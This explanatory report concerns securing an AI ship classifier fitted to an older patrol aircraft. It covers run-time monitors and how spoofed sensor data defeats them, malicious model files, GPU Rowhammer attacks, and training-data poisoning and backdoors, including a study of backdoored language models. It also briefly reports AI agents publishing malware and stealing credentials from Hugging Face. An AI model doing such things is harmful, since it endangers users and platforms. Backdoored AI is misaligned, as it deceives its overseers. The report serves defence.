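The engineer has to choose $h$ so that the backup can keep the machine safe from every state in $S$. Consider an aircraft that is diving at $v$ = 100 metres per second. The backup needs $t$ = 1 second to roll the wings level, then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of $a$ = 40 metres per second squared. The engineer also wants a margin of $m$ = 50 metres. If $z$ is the height above the ground, then

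$$h(x) = z - vt - \frac{v^2}{2a} - m$$

The aircraft loses 100 metres during the roll and 125 metres during the pull-up. At a height of 400 metres, $h$ is 125 and the model keeps control. At 275 metres, $h$ is zero and the backup must take over. A monitor that waited for the aircraft to reach 50 metres would act far too late. At twice the speed, the backup would need to take over at 750 metres.

Engineers call this arrangement, with its abrupt switch to a backup, Simplex. The tutorial also covers filters that make the smallest change needed to keep a command safe:

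$$u_{\rm act} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\rm des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side of the inequality is the rate at which the remaining room changes. The function $\alpha$ shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set, so the room may decrease quickly when there is plenty but cannot decrease once there is none. This makes the motion smoother, but the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, which makes the monitor harder to verify.

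The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, in service since 2014, uses the same idea to protect pilots from their own mistakes and from blackouts under heavy acceleration. It continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the aircraft has almost no room left to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot. It has saved more than ten pilots. The complex component here is the pilot, which shows that a monitor can work without any information about how the component it oversees makes decisions.

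An attacker can defeat run-time assurance by feeding the monitor false data about the system's state. The data bus has no authentication, so a hijacked card might send a false height under another device's address, and the monitor would then calculate $h$ correctly but from the wrong height. The monitor therefore needs its own processor and must receive sensor readings over a connection that the AI component cannot access.

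### Wrong advice within safe limits

A ship classifier has no failure as easy to detect as an aircraft about to hit the ground. A monitor could check that each label has the right format, belongs to the list of known classes and arrives at a sensible rate. If the radar can estimate a ship's length, the monitor could also reject the label "fishing boat" for a contact 130 metres long. But if the model labels a small missile boat as a fishing boat with a score of 97 percent, the label passes all these checks, because some fishing boats are that size. A simple rule that reliably told the two apart would catch the error, but it would also make the model unnecessary.

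This leaves the crew as the main check, and people are not very good at it. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI too heavily may miss whatever it misses and lose the skill to work without it. They also advise operators to compare a model's false alarms with how often the event it detects actually occurs. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 ships the patrol aircraft sees are warships, and the model labels 95 percent of warships and 95 percent of other ships correctly. It would flag about 10 real warships and 50 other ships, so about five in six warship alerts would be wrong. A crew could soon stop paying attention to them, as operators did with the constantly red intrusion alarm that GAO's auditors described in 2018.

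The air force can limit the effects of a false label. The display could show the camera image beside each label, mark the label as the model's estimate and keep it visually distinct from a radar contact. The mission computer could be designed not to use labels for navigation or weapons. An attacker who corrupted the model could then mislead the crew but could not directly control navigation or weapons. These measures offer less protection if the crew has only seconds to decide, because a person with no time to look at the image is relying on the label alone.

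### What zero trust means for old equipment

Zero trust requires each device to prove its identity, which a 1980s terminal cannot do. Federal News Network's *Zero trust for weapons systems will be a 'heavy lift' for DoD* (2024) reported that the Pentagon's 2027 deadline for ordinary computer networks did not cover tanks and aircraft, and that retrofitting some existing weapons was nearly impossible. Officials did want to include weapons' support systems, such as those for logistics and maintenance. Zero trust is hard to apply even at fixed installations. In a pilot project to protect five water systems and two wastewater systems at Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany, the team targeted 38 of the 91 activities in the standard for ordinary networks.

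In November 2025 the Department of War published a separate list for equipment of this kind, *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon posts guidance on implementing zero trust for operational technology*, it contains 105 activities, 84 at the minimum level and 21 at an advanced one. The guidance does not cover the inside of a weapon system. It applies to the electricity supply to a weapon, but not to the targeting or firing systems inside it. It would therefore cover the power supply of the patrol aircraft's base, but not the data bus, the mission computer or the AI card.

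The list is still a useful guide to what the Pentagon may later expect on board. Owners should issue a digital certificate, a file that proves a device's identity, to each device that can hold one, and either mark the rest for retirement or document an exception based on risk. Devices that cannot run antivirus software need some other protection. Normally only government-issued equipment may connect, which would exclude a contractor's own laptop, and someone has to scan and approve the equipment's software first. The Department of War also rejects the argument that isolated systems are exempt, because insiders, temporary connections and removable media can all bypass an air gap.

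The exceptions are realistic, but hardly any device on a 1980s bus could hold a certificate, so a program office could comply by writing an exception for nearly every device without making the bus any safer. The April 2026 interagency guide from CISA and its co-authors is more practical. It calls wholesale use of office-network methods neither reasonable nor feasible, and recommends compensating controls, which put protection around a device that cannot protect itself. One example is a gateway that wraps an old protocol in a secure connection, so the checking happens outside the old equipment.

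The guide generally ranks digital signatures above encryption. A signature is a code that a sender calculates from the message and a secret key, and a receiver can use it to detect a forged or altered message. Signed messages remain readable, so an expired certificate need not stop the equipment from working. But signatures do not fit easily on an old bus. A MIL-STD-1553 message carries at most 32 data words, or 512 bits of content, and a widely used kind of signature would take up all 512 bits, leaving no room for the ship's class. A gateway could check the signature on a modern link and then pass the message to the bus without the signature. This would confirm that a label came from the card but not that the label was right, since a compromised card would sign false labels too.

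In December 2025 Randy Resnick, of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, said that operational technology should reach the minimum level of zero trust by the end of fiscal 2030 and the advanced level by fiscal 2033, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). He added that the dates could change, and his office's slides, published by the Department of War (2025), mark them as "Notional". The Pentagon had not yet set deadlines for weapons. In February 2026 it was still planning its guidance for them, according to MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts*.

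By December 2026 the 2030 target also covered weapons. UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*, which summarises a Defense News report, describes 2030 as the date for beginning the rollout. The target may therefore have changed from a finishing date to a starting date, although the second-hand summary could be imprecise. A Coast Guard official quoted in the article said that certifying a gun system takes 15 years. At that pace, work that began in 2030 would finish in 2045. The official also said that some hardware changes require opening a ship's hull.

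Resnick also explained that operators cannot treat a water or power system under attack like an office computer, because shutting it down would cause the disruption the attacker wants. On the patrol aircraft, the crew could safely lose the classifier but not the instruments that show height and speed. Letting the crew disconnect the AI component alone therefore makes the zero-trust response to an intrusion much easier.

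### A placement for the patrol aircraft

The air force's best option is to put the graphics-processor card in its own small enclosure, off the data bus. A one-way link would send the card a copy of the camera's images. A second one-way link would carry the card's labels to a gateway, a simple device with a fixed program, which would replace the card as terminal 12 on the bus. The card could then send the mission computer only labels and could not read radar reports.

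Each label could fit into one 16-bit word, with five bits for the class of ship, seven for the score and four to identify which of the last 16 images it describes. The mission computer could work out the bearing and range from the camera's direction and the radar. A 16-bit word has only 65,536 possible values, so at 50 per second testers could send every one to the gateway and check the result in about 22 minutes. They would still have to test unusual timing and sequences, but they could not test a general-purpose network connection nearly as thoroughly.

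The gateway would discard labels with undefined classes or impossible scores and limit how many labels it passed on per second. If labels stopped arriving or the crew switched the card off, the display would show no labels and the crew would identify ships by eye, as before. CISA and its partners recommend this kind of fallback and advise buyers to insist on control over when AI features are active.

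This arrangement closes most of the route from the card into the host system. It does not protect the card's maintenance port, so technicians would need a laptop that they never connect to the mission computer. It also does not stop a poisoned model or a repainted ship from producing a false label. The air force would have to design, certify and stock spares for a gateway that no other aircraft uses. The card would also receive no radar data, which might have made its labels more accurate. If later tests showed a large benefit from radar data, the air force could add a one-way feed of selected radar reports, though this would give a thief more data to steal.

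A program manager might prefer to give the card its own screen and omit the gateway. This would be cheaper, faster to install and safer for the host system, but crew members would have to match labels on one screen with contacts on another, perhaps while tracking dozens of ships. That burden is reasonable during a trial, and a few months of flights would show whether crews use the labels enough to justify building 40 gateways.

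## Checking the model file, software libraries and hardware

The gateway limits what a compromised card can do to the patrol aircraft, but the air force still has to check whether the card and its software can be trusted. The air force makes almost none of this hardware and software itself. It gets them through a supply chain, the series of people and companies that make, alter or deliver a product's parts.

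The supply chain begins with a base model, a general-purpose model that another organisation has already trained, often on millions of ordinary photographs. Five thousand images are few for training a classifier from random weights, so suppose the contractor downloaded a free base model and fine-tuned it, which means continuing its training, on the ship images. The contractor used software libraries from volunteers and large companies, which depend on other libraries. It then converted the model into a compact form for the card. The card needs a driver from the chipmaker and firmware, which is software stored in the hardware. Another company mounted the chip and its memory on a rugged board. The air force probably has a contract with only one or two of these suppliers.

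### Model files that run code

A model file ought to be a list of numbers, but some formats also contain instructions. The best-known is pickle, the standard way to save data in Python, the programming language most AI developers use. As *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains, Python rebuilds a saved model by carrying out the file's instructions in order, and some of these import a function and run it with values from the file. A software library might use this to call the function that reads the model's weights into memory. An attacker can instead name a function that passes commands to the operating system, and those commands run as soon as someone loads the file, before the model is used.

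Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of models, released a safer format called Safetensors in September 2022. A Safetensors file has a header giving the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader has nothing to execute. According to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the loader also rejects any file whose listed blocks don't exactly fill the space after the header, so a program can't be hidden at the end.

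Many developers have kept using pickle. Kellas and colleagues found that about 45 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model in March 2025, and that 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only in that format. Attackers also prefer it. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports three months of scanning on a copy of Hugging Face run by the Chinese company Ant Group. The scans found 91 malicious models, 76 of which used pickle or a closely related format. The other 15 used a feature of the Keras library that lets model authors include custom code.

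PyTorch, the main library for developing models, has a restricted loader that permits only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 percent of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files had a model the loader would reject, and some library makers switch the loader off to avoid complaints. PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyzes a library's source code to identify which functions a genuine model from that library needs, then blocks all others. It stopped all 84 malicious models in a test and loaded 79.8 percent of 252 harmless ones. The public would be annoyed if one harmless model in five failed to load, but an air force that loads one model a year could ask the contractor for a different format.

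### Recent cases on public repositories

In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs discovered two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in an open-source industry group's catalogue of attacks, the models opened a connection to the attacker's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had missed them because their files were broken. A ReversingLabs researcher told CyberScoop that the scanner examined a file's contents only after confirming that the file was valid. Python executes a pickle file's instructions as it reads them, so the malicious code ran before Python reached the damaged part. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report, and the scanner now handles broken files better.

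More recently, attackers have hidden code in the files that accompany the weights. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release. It copied the release's description almost word for word and told users to run a loading script, which on Windows fetched a program that stole passwords. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer considers that figure almost certainly inflated. Buyers should therefore treat a model's popularity as weak evidence that it is safe.

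In November 2026 the security company JFrog caught an AI agent publishing similar traps, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). If the user had agreed to trust outside code, a configuration file made the loading library run the attacker's Python code before reading any weights. One fake model contained no weights and drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Safetensors would not have helped in either case, because the malicious code was outside the weights file. A safer practice is to take only the weights from a repository and load them with a program obtained elsewhere.

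Two days after JFrog's discovery, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public models on the site and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All were language models in the GGUF format, whose loaders ignore anything after the last block of weights. One attacker had hidden a remote-control program there. Days later, the attacker changed the chat template, a small program in the file that adds text to each conversation, so that the model's replies would include a request to run the command that unpacked the hidden program. A mechanic's assistant could contain this kind of trap, but a ship classifier could not, because it doesn't hold conversations.

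Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. This rate is reassuring about crude attacks on anyone who downloads a file, but much less so about a state targeting a particular contractor. The site itself is also a target. In July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers and steal credentials, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but an intruder with enough access could replace a good file with a bad one, so a buyer needs a way to check a download that does not depend on the site.

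### Why a clean file can contain a bad model

Malware scanners look for suspicious functions, commands and fragments of known programs. A backdoor in the weights contains none of these. Imagine a tiny model that calculates its score for "warship" as

$$s = 3a + wb$$

Here $a$ is the number of gun-like shapes in the image, and $b$ is 1 if a certain painted pattern is visible and 0 otherwise. In a model without a backdoor, $w$ might be 0. In a backdoored model it might be −10, so any ship with the pattern scores too low to be classified as a warship. Both model files hold two ordinary numbers in the same format, and both would pass a malware scan. In a real classifier, the effect may be spread over millions of weights.

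Cleaning the file does not remove a backdoor in the model's weights either. Düzgün's tool removes hidden programs from a GGUF file and rebuilds it with the same weights, so the backdoor would remain. Finding one requires methods that examine the training data and the model's behaviour.

Engineers often make a model smaller and faster through quantisation, which rounds its weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the rounding activates hidden behaviour, so a model can pass every test at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation. The air force should test the quantised file, since that is the one the aircraft will carry.

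### Libraries and drivers

Attackers can also compromise the tools used to build AI software. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the same name as a component of PyTorch. Python's installation program gave the public index priority over PyTorch's own, so it could install the malicious package with a preview version of the library. The package then sent usernames and private files to the attacker. A contractor's developer could install such a package without choosing anything suspicious.

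Drivers deserve particular care because they run with nearly unlimited privileges and take requests from ordinary programs. The Hacker News (2026) describes GPUBreach, an attack in which researchers used a compromised graphics processor to corrupt memory it shares with NVIDIA's driver. This triggered bugs in the driver and gave the researchers full control of the host computer. The attack worked even when the hardware that restricts the graphics processor's memory access was switched on.

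If the card is in its own enclosure behind the gateway, such an attack would give the attacker control of the small computer that runs the classifier, but not of the mission computer. The same driver bug could be far more serious if the card and the mission computer shared a chassis.

### Memory faults that change the weights

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times per second. Reading a row also drains a little charge from the rows next to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads one row so often between refreshes that a bit flips in a neighbouring row, which the program has no permission to change. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate this on a discrete graphics card.

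The University of Toronto researchers attacked four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA cards for 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on an RTX A6000 workstation card and none on an A100 server card or an RTX 3080 laptop card. On the A6000, a flip required at least 12,300 reads of a neighbouring row within one refresh period of about 23 milliseconds. The chip has a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it apparently tracks only 16 rows per bank, and the researchers overwhelmed it by reading more rows than that.

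They then used four of the flips against five well-known image classifiers whose weights were 16-bit numbers. Such a number represents

$$(-1)^{\sigma} \times 2^{e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{m}{1024}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is one bit for the sign, $e$ is a five-bit exponent and $m$ is a ten-bit fraction. The weight 0.5 has $e$ = 14, or 01110 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, $e$ becomes 30 and the weight becomes 32,768. If the last bit of $m$ flips, the weight becomes about 0.5005.

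Two of the four flips hit the first bit of the exponent and, in the worst of 50 attempts per model, cut average accuracy from 71 percent to below 0.1 percent. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect.

The attacker had to run a program on the same card as the victim, and the card's error correction had to be off. The patrol aircraft would not normally meet either condition. Error correction stores extra check bits with the data, which allow the card to repair a single flipped bit and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10 percent and took up about 6.5 percent of the memory. NVIDIA told owners concerned about the attack to switch error correction on.

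That advice was outdated after about a year. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) read the rows next to their target much more often than they read the decoy rows that kept the chip's defence busy. The table compares the two experiments.

| | GPUHammer (2025) | GPUThor (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with bit flips | RTX A6000 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 |
| Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | 16 | About 72,000 to 377,000 |
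| Result with error correction on | Not attempted | Crashes and control of the host computer, on the A6000 |

With so many flips, some fall too close together for the check bits to correct. On the A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card could detect but not repair, about one per hour, and each one stopped the card until someone reset it. They also caused a triple flip that the card misidentified as a single flip, so its attempted repair changed a fourth bit without reporting an error. They used these faults to take over the computer containing the card. Preparation took four days, and the attack gained access to protected memory in under two minutes. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

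Military cards use related parts. A rugged card from Wolf Advanced Technology has a graphics chip of the same generation, Ampere, and the same type of memory, GDDR6 (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2021). The Toronto team did not test that card, and its memory chips may differ. The team found no flips on several cards with other memory types or on newer GDDR6 cards. A later Wolf card uses GDDR7 memory and fits systems built for the Ampere cards, according to Military Embedded Systems' *WOLF Launches Rugged VPX Modules Powered by NVIDIA® Blackwell*. GDDR7 chips have built-in error correction, but Lin and colleagues warn that multiple flips could defeat that too.

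For the patrol aircraft, Rowhammer is a lesser worry than a bad model file, because an attacker would first have to get a program onto the card. The main danger is that it could give a program with few privileges complete control. The air force should turn on error correction anyway, since cosmic radiation also flips bits and is stronger at altitude. Before each flight, the card could also reload its weights from protected storage and classify a few dozen images with known answers. This test would expose a collapse in accuracy like the one in the 2025 experiment, but probably not a subtle change.

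### Counterfeit parts

Counterfeiting requires much less skill than a Rowhammer attack. A dishonest seller can remove used chips from scrap, clean them, print new markings on them and sell them as unused or as a grade that tolerates more heat. The part often works at first, then fails early or malfunctions in the cold. The temptation to counterfeit grows once the original maker stops production, because the remaining customers have to buy from brokers. This probably happens long before the aircraft retires. A part with a deliberately added circuit or altered firmware would be more dangerous, but would take far more effort to make.

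### How old aircraft change the problem

Office software receives regular fixes, but a program office often freezes its libraries at the versions it certified. PyTorch added a restricted loader in version 1.13, in November 2022, but made it the default only in version 2.6. A team that froze a version before 1.13 does not have the loader, and a team using versions 1.13 through 2.5 has to remember to request it. Newer libraries can also bring back old problems. Keras added a safe mode after version 2.12, but Smith and Ingram found that it still loads files from older versions in the old, unsafe way, so an attacker can bypass safe mode by labeling a file as old.

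Scanners also become outdated quickly on computers without a network connection. Hugging Face's scanner improved after the 2025 incident, but a copy on an isolated military computer would keep missing broken pickle files until someone manually installed the update. Some scanners send files to a company's servers for analysis, which a military buyer could not allow for a model trained on its own reconnaissance images.

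A commercial supplier learns about faults from its customers' crash reports. An isolated aircraft sends none, so the supplier may not know which driver version the aircraft runs or that the driver crashes every tenth flight. Hugging Face can remove a malicious model from its site within a day, but it cannot recall the copy on the aircraft. Few companies make rugged graphics cards, so the buyer may also have little leverage to get better records, and it has to keep the card it chooses for years. The recommended defence against Rowhammer failed after little more than a year, and many programs would need longer than that to replace a card on 40 aircraft.

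However, most of the malicious models found so far would achieve little on the aircraft. The 2025 pickle models had to connect to an internet address, and the fake OpenAI repository's script had to download its main program from the internet. The GGUF attacker activated the trap by changing a file after some users had downloaded it, and a frozen copy would never have received the change. But all of these attacks could succeed at the contractor's office, where developers download models and packages every day on connected computers. The air force should therefore put more effort into checking how the contractor builds the model than into scanning for malware on the aircraft.

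American policy formally covers this work. DoD (2025), the Pentagon's guide to cybersecurity for AI systems, applies to systems that contractors operate on the department's behalf. It does not apply retroactively to AI systems already in operation, but it encourages their owners to adopt it during upgrades and annual reviews. It also allows a model to inherit protections from the computers on which it runs. A 1980s aircraft has few protections to inherit, so the card needs its own.

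### Provenance and the bill of materials

The contractor's first job is to record provenance, meaning where each part came from and what happened to it afterwards. For the model, this includes the exact version of the base model, the training images, the training program and its settings, and the people who ran it. A hash identifies each file. It is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Even a truthful record can be incomplete, because the contractor may know where it downloaded the base model but not who trained it or on which images.

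The bill of materials turns these records into a list of every software part, model and dataset in the product. A short one for the invented aircraft might look like this, with hardware included:

| Part | Identity on record | Supplier | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Public image classifier, Safetensors file, version and hash | University laboratory | Its original training photographs |
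| Training data | 5,000 labelled ship images, set 1, hash | Air force; contractor added labels | Whether every label is right |
| Training libraries | PyTorch 2.6 and each package it requires, with hashes | Open-source projects | Flaws not yet discovered |
| Conversion program | Version, settings and hash | Chipmaker | Effects of rounding on rare images |
| Model weights | Release 1, 8-bit, 10 megabytes, hash and signature | Contractor | Hidden behaviour |
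| Inference library | Version and hash | Chipmaker | Flaws found after certification |
| Driver and firmware | Versions and hashes | Chipmaker | Most of the source code |
| Graphics card | Serial number, chip, memory type, error correction on | Rugged-card maker | History of individual memory chips |

A bill of materials is most useful when a new vulnerability is disclosed. After GPUThor was published, an owner with a complete list could have looked up which aircraft carried the affected type of memory instead of opening enclosures to check. But the list only identifies parts and cannot show whether they are safe. A backdoored model would appear in it with the correct version and hash. The list also goes out of date as soon as a mechanic replaces a card without recording the new serial number.

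### Signing and rebuilding

Smith and Ingram advise organisations to use hashes or digital signatures to confirm that a model is authentic. The contractor should sign the weights on the computer that produced them, immediately after conversion, and keep the secret key on a separate device. If a depot signs the file a month later, the signature proves only that nobody has changed it since the depot signed it. Technicians need a way to verify the signature without a network. A signature cannot detect problems introduced before signing, such as poisoned training images.

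A more demanding check is to have a second team compile the libraries from source code on its own computers and compare the result with what the contractor delivered. If the build process is designed to give identical output each time, any difference points to an error or tampering. The check will miss malicious code in the source, since both teams would compile it. It is also impossible where the chipmaker supplies only compiled code, as is usual for firmware and common for drivers.

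Rebuilding a model is harder because repeated training rarely produces exactly the same weights. Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In 16-bit arithmetic, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because at that size the format can store only even numbers. So (2,048 + 1) − 2,048 gives 0, while (2,048 − 2,048) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which it adds the pieces can vary between runs. Each tiny difference then affects the next adjustment to the weights.

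The second team can still compare how the two models behave on the same test images, or the air force can fly the model its own team trained. Flying its own model would rule out tampering with the contractor's file, but that model would inherit any fault in the base model or the training images. Repeating only the conversion takes less work and often produces an identical file, so it is a good minimum check.

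### Scanning and inspecting

The air force can load and scan a model file on an isolated computer that holds nothing of value before installing it on the aircraft. Scanners based on lists of forbidden functions are easy to evade. Kellas and colleagues got past two leading ones, once with a function missing from the lists and once by calling a forbidden function indirectly. A strict rule about formats works better than a scanner. If the air force accepts only Safetensors files and refuses any script that comes with them, it no longer has to recognise malicious pickle files. It still has to trust the software that loads the files, and the rule will not stop a backdoor in the weights.

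Hardware inspection comes last. Inspectors can compare a card's markings and weight with those of a known genuine one, X-ray the chips, measure power use and run the card hot and cold. Opening a chip to examine its circuits reveals more but destroys it, so inspectors can do this only to a sample. Suppose the air force buys 60 cards, including spares, and three of them are counterfeit. If a laboratory opens five at random, the probability that it misses all three is

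$$\frac{55 \times 54 \times 53}{60 \times 59 \times 58} \approx 0.77$$

Cheap checks on all 60 cards are therefore a better use of money than a thorough examination of five, unless inspectors suspect a whole batch. Buying the cards directly from the manufacturer, if it still makes them, removes much of the need for either kind of inspection. Inspection would not have revealed the weakness in the Toronto team's cards, which were genuine NVIDIA products.

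## Protecting training data and searching for backdoors

A genuine card and a clean model file do not protect the crew if the model was trained on tampered images. The patrol aircraft's classifier was trained on the photographs used for the free base model and on the 5,000 labelled ship images. An attacker who altered either set could change what the crew sees without access to the aircraft.

### How poisoned examples change a model

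Training looks for the model weights, $\theta$, that give the lowest total error on the training examples. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some examples so that the weights with the lowest error also serve the attacker's purpose. If $C$ is the set of clean examples and $P$ the set of poisoned ones, training computes

$$\theta^*(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, C \cup P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

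Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for image $x$, $y$ is the label and $\ell$ measures the error. The attacker, who can supply at most $M$ examples, chooses them to make some goal $G$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{|P| \le M} \; G\big(\theta^*(P)\big)$$

If $G$ counts mistakes on all images, the attack makes the model less accurate overall, which is called general degradation. If $G$ counts mistakes on one chosen subject, such as a particular frigate, the attack produces a targeted error. If $G$ counts mistakes only on images that contain a trigger, the attack creates a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal general degradation, so an attacker who wants the model to enter service would prefer a targeted error or a backdoor.

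The simplest way to create a backdoor, as *NT-ML* (2025) describes, is to add the trigger to some training images and change their labels. The earlier two-term "warship" score, $s = 3a + wb$, shows why this works. In that score, $b$ is 1 only if a painted pattern is visible. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 training images show warships with the pattern, labelled "fishing boat". Training lowers $w$ until those images get low scores. In the other 4,950 images $b$ is 0, so they don't affect $w$, and the model's accuracy on ships without the pattern stays the same.

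Anyone who can recognise a warship could spot those 50 wrong labels, so researchers have developed clean-label attacks, in which every label looks correct. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, explains one method, called feature collision. The attacker makes faint changes to a picture of, for example, a fishing boat, so that the model's internal numbers for it resemble those for a particular warship. The model learns to label such numbers "fishing boat" and later gives the warship the same label. This worked about 60 percent of the time on a model with ten classes. However, the attacker needed complete knowledge of the model, and the method affects only one input or a few.

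In *Narcissus*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) removed some of these limits. Their attack produced a true backdoor while keeping the training labels correct, and it required only typical examples of the class the attacker wanted the model to report. It also worked when they placed the trigger in a real scene. According to *NT-ML*, clean-label attacks still tend to succeed less often than attacks that change labels.

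### How few documents can backdoor a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples however small a percentage of the training data they make up. Earlier studies of language models measured poisoning as a percentage, which made large models look safer because they train on more text and an attacker would have to supply more of it. Souly and Rando's team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in London.

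Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. A backdoored model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

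The two-term ship model suggests part of the reason. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to change how the model responds to it. In a real model, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on clean examples can affect that response more. When Souly and colleagues continued training some backdoored models on clean text alone, the trigger gradually became less reliable.

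The team's main experiment used a backdoor that produces gibberish, a modest goal for an attacker, because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they made an existing model switch from English to German, and they fine-tuned two chat models to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the team increased the clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that normally follows. They also did not try a subtle behaviour, such as recommending the wrong part for one type of aircraft.

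These results matter most for a mechanic's assistant or a staff officer's summariser. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service already uses commercial language models, which learn partly from public text, according to ExecutiveGov. The figure of 250 does not apply to the ship classifier, which is a far smaller model of a different kind. 250 images would be one in 20 of its training set.

### Radar, radio and camera models

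The public experiment closest to a military classifier used MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of tanks and other ground vehicles. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) trained a model to distinguish eight types of vehicle. The team, which included the German radar maker Hensoldt and the German Aerospace Center, then altered the image backgrounds in ways that depended on the vehicle type.

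| Change to the images | Accuracy on test images with the same change | Accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 99.05% |
| One background pixel set according to vehicle type | 99.3% | 92.68% |
| Faint background noise specific to each vehicle type | 99.86% | 82.18% |

The model had learned to rely on the background instead of the vehicle, and the altered test images hid the problem. If the patrol aircraft's contractor sets aside some of its own 5,000 images for testing, a fault in its image processing would affect the training and test images in the same way. The air force therefore needs test images from other flights, processed and labelled by other people. Scharf and colleagues altered every training image, which few outsiders could do, and this degraded the model generally rather than creating a backdoor. But a model can also learn to rely on the background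 by accident, for example if most of the frigate pictures come from one harbour.

The team could also find the altered pixel without any clean images, by calculating how much each pixel contributed to the model's decisions. They could calculate this exactly because they used a tensor network, a kind of model from quantum physics. Most image classifiers are neural networks, for which the calculation is only approximate.

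In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) attacked a model that recognises how a radio transmitter encodes its signal. Their simulated attacker made some transmissions strong enough for the amplifier to distort them, and the distortion served as the trigger. With 5 percent of the signals poisoned, about 95 percent of triggered signals fooled the model. Two earlier attacks, which edited recordings instead, needed 12 and 15 percent to do as well. The defences they tried against the new attack did not stop it. However, the attacker also changed the labels, so someone who controlled only a transmitter could not have carried out the attack.

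Physical objects can also trigger backdoors in models that process camera images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) showed that everyday objects that people wore or held could set off backdoors in face-recognition models. In *DETOUR* (2026), the trigger was a mug. The researchers photographed it from several angles and inserted it into training images at many sizes and positions, so the backdoor would work from different distances and viewpoints. *MOBA* (2025) applies a similar idea to lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The attacker alters a small part of a public dataset using simulated reflections, then sets off the backdoor with a real object.

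A trigger would be much harder to use on a ship several kilometres away than on a mug. Spray, haze and glare would change how a painted trigger looked, and at long range it might cover only a few pixels. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier work in which triggers drawn by computer worked poorly when transferred to real objects such as traffic signs. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), most research still concerns image classification on standard public benchmarks. That research therefore gives only a rough idea of how well a trigger would work at sea.

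### What differs for a military buyer

A secret dataset is harder for outsiders to alter than a public one, but fewer independent experts can examine it. A small dataset is easier to check, but each image has more influence on the model. Secrecy also gives less protection against insiders who have access to the data. The contractor's labellers, for example, see every image and assign the labels the model learns from.

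*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes semantic backdoors, whose trigger is something already in the picture, such as a red car. The attacker only has to mislabel the images that contain the trigger and does not need to edit them. In the patrol aircraft's training data, a labeller might give the wrong class to every warship with a particular kind of crane on deck.

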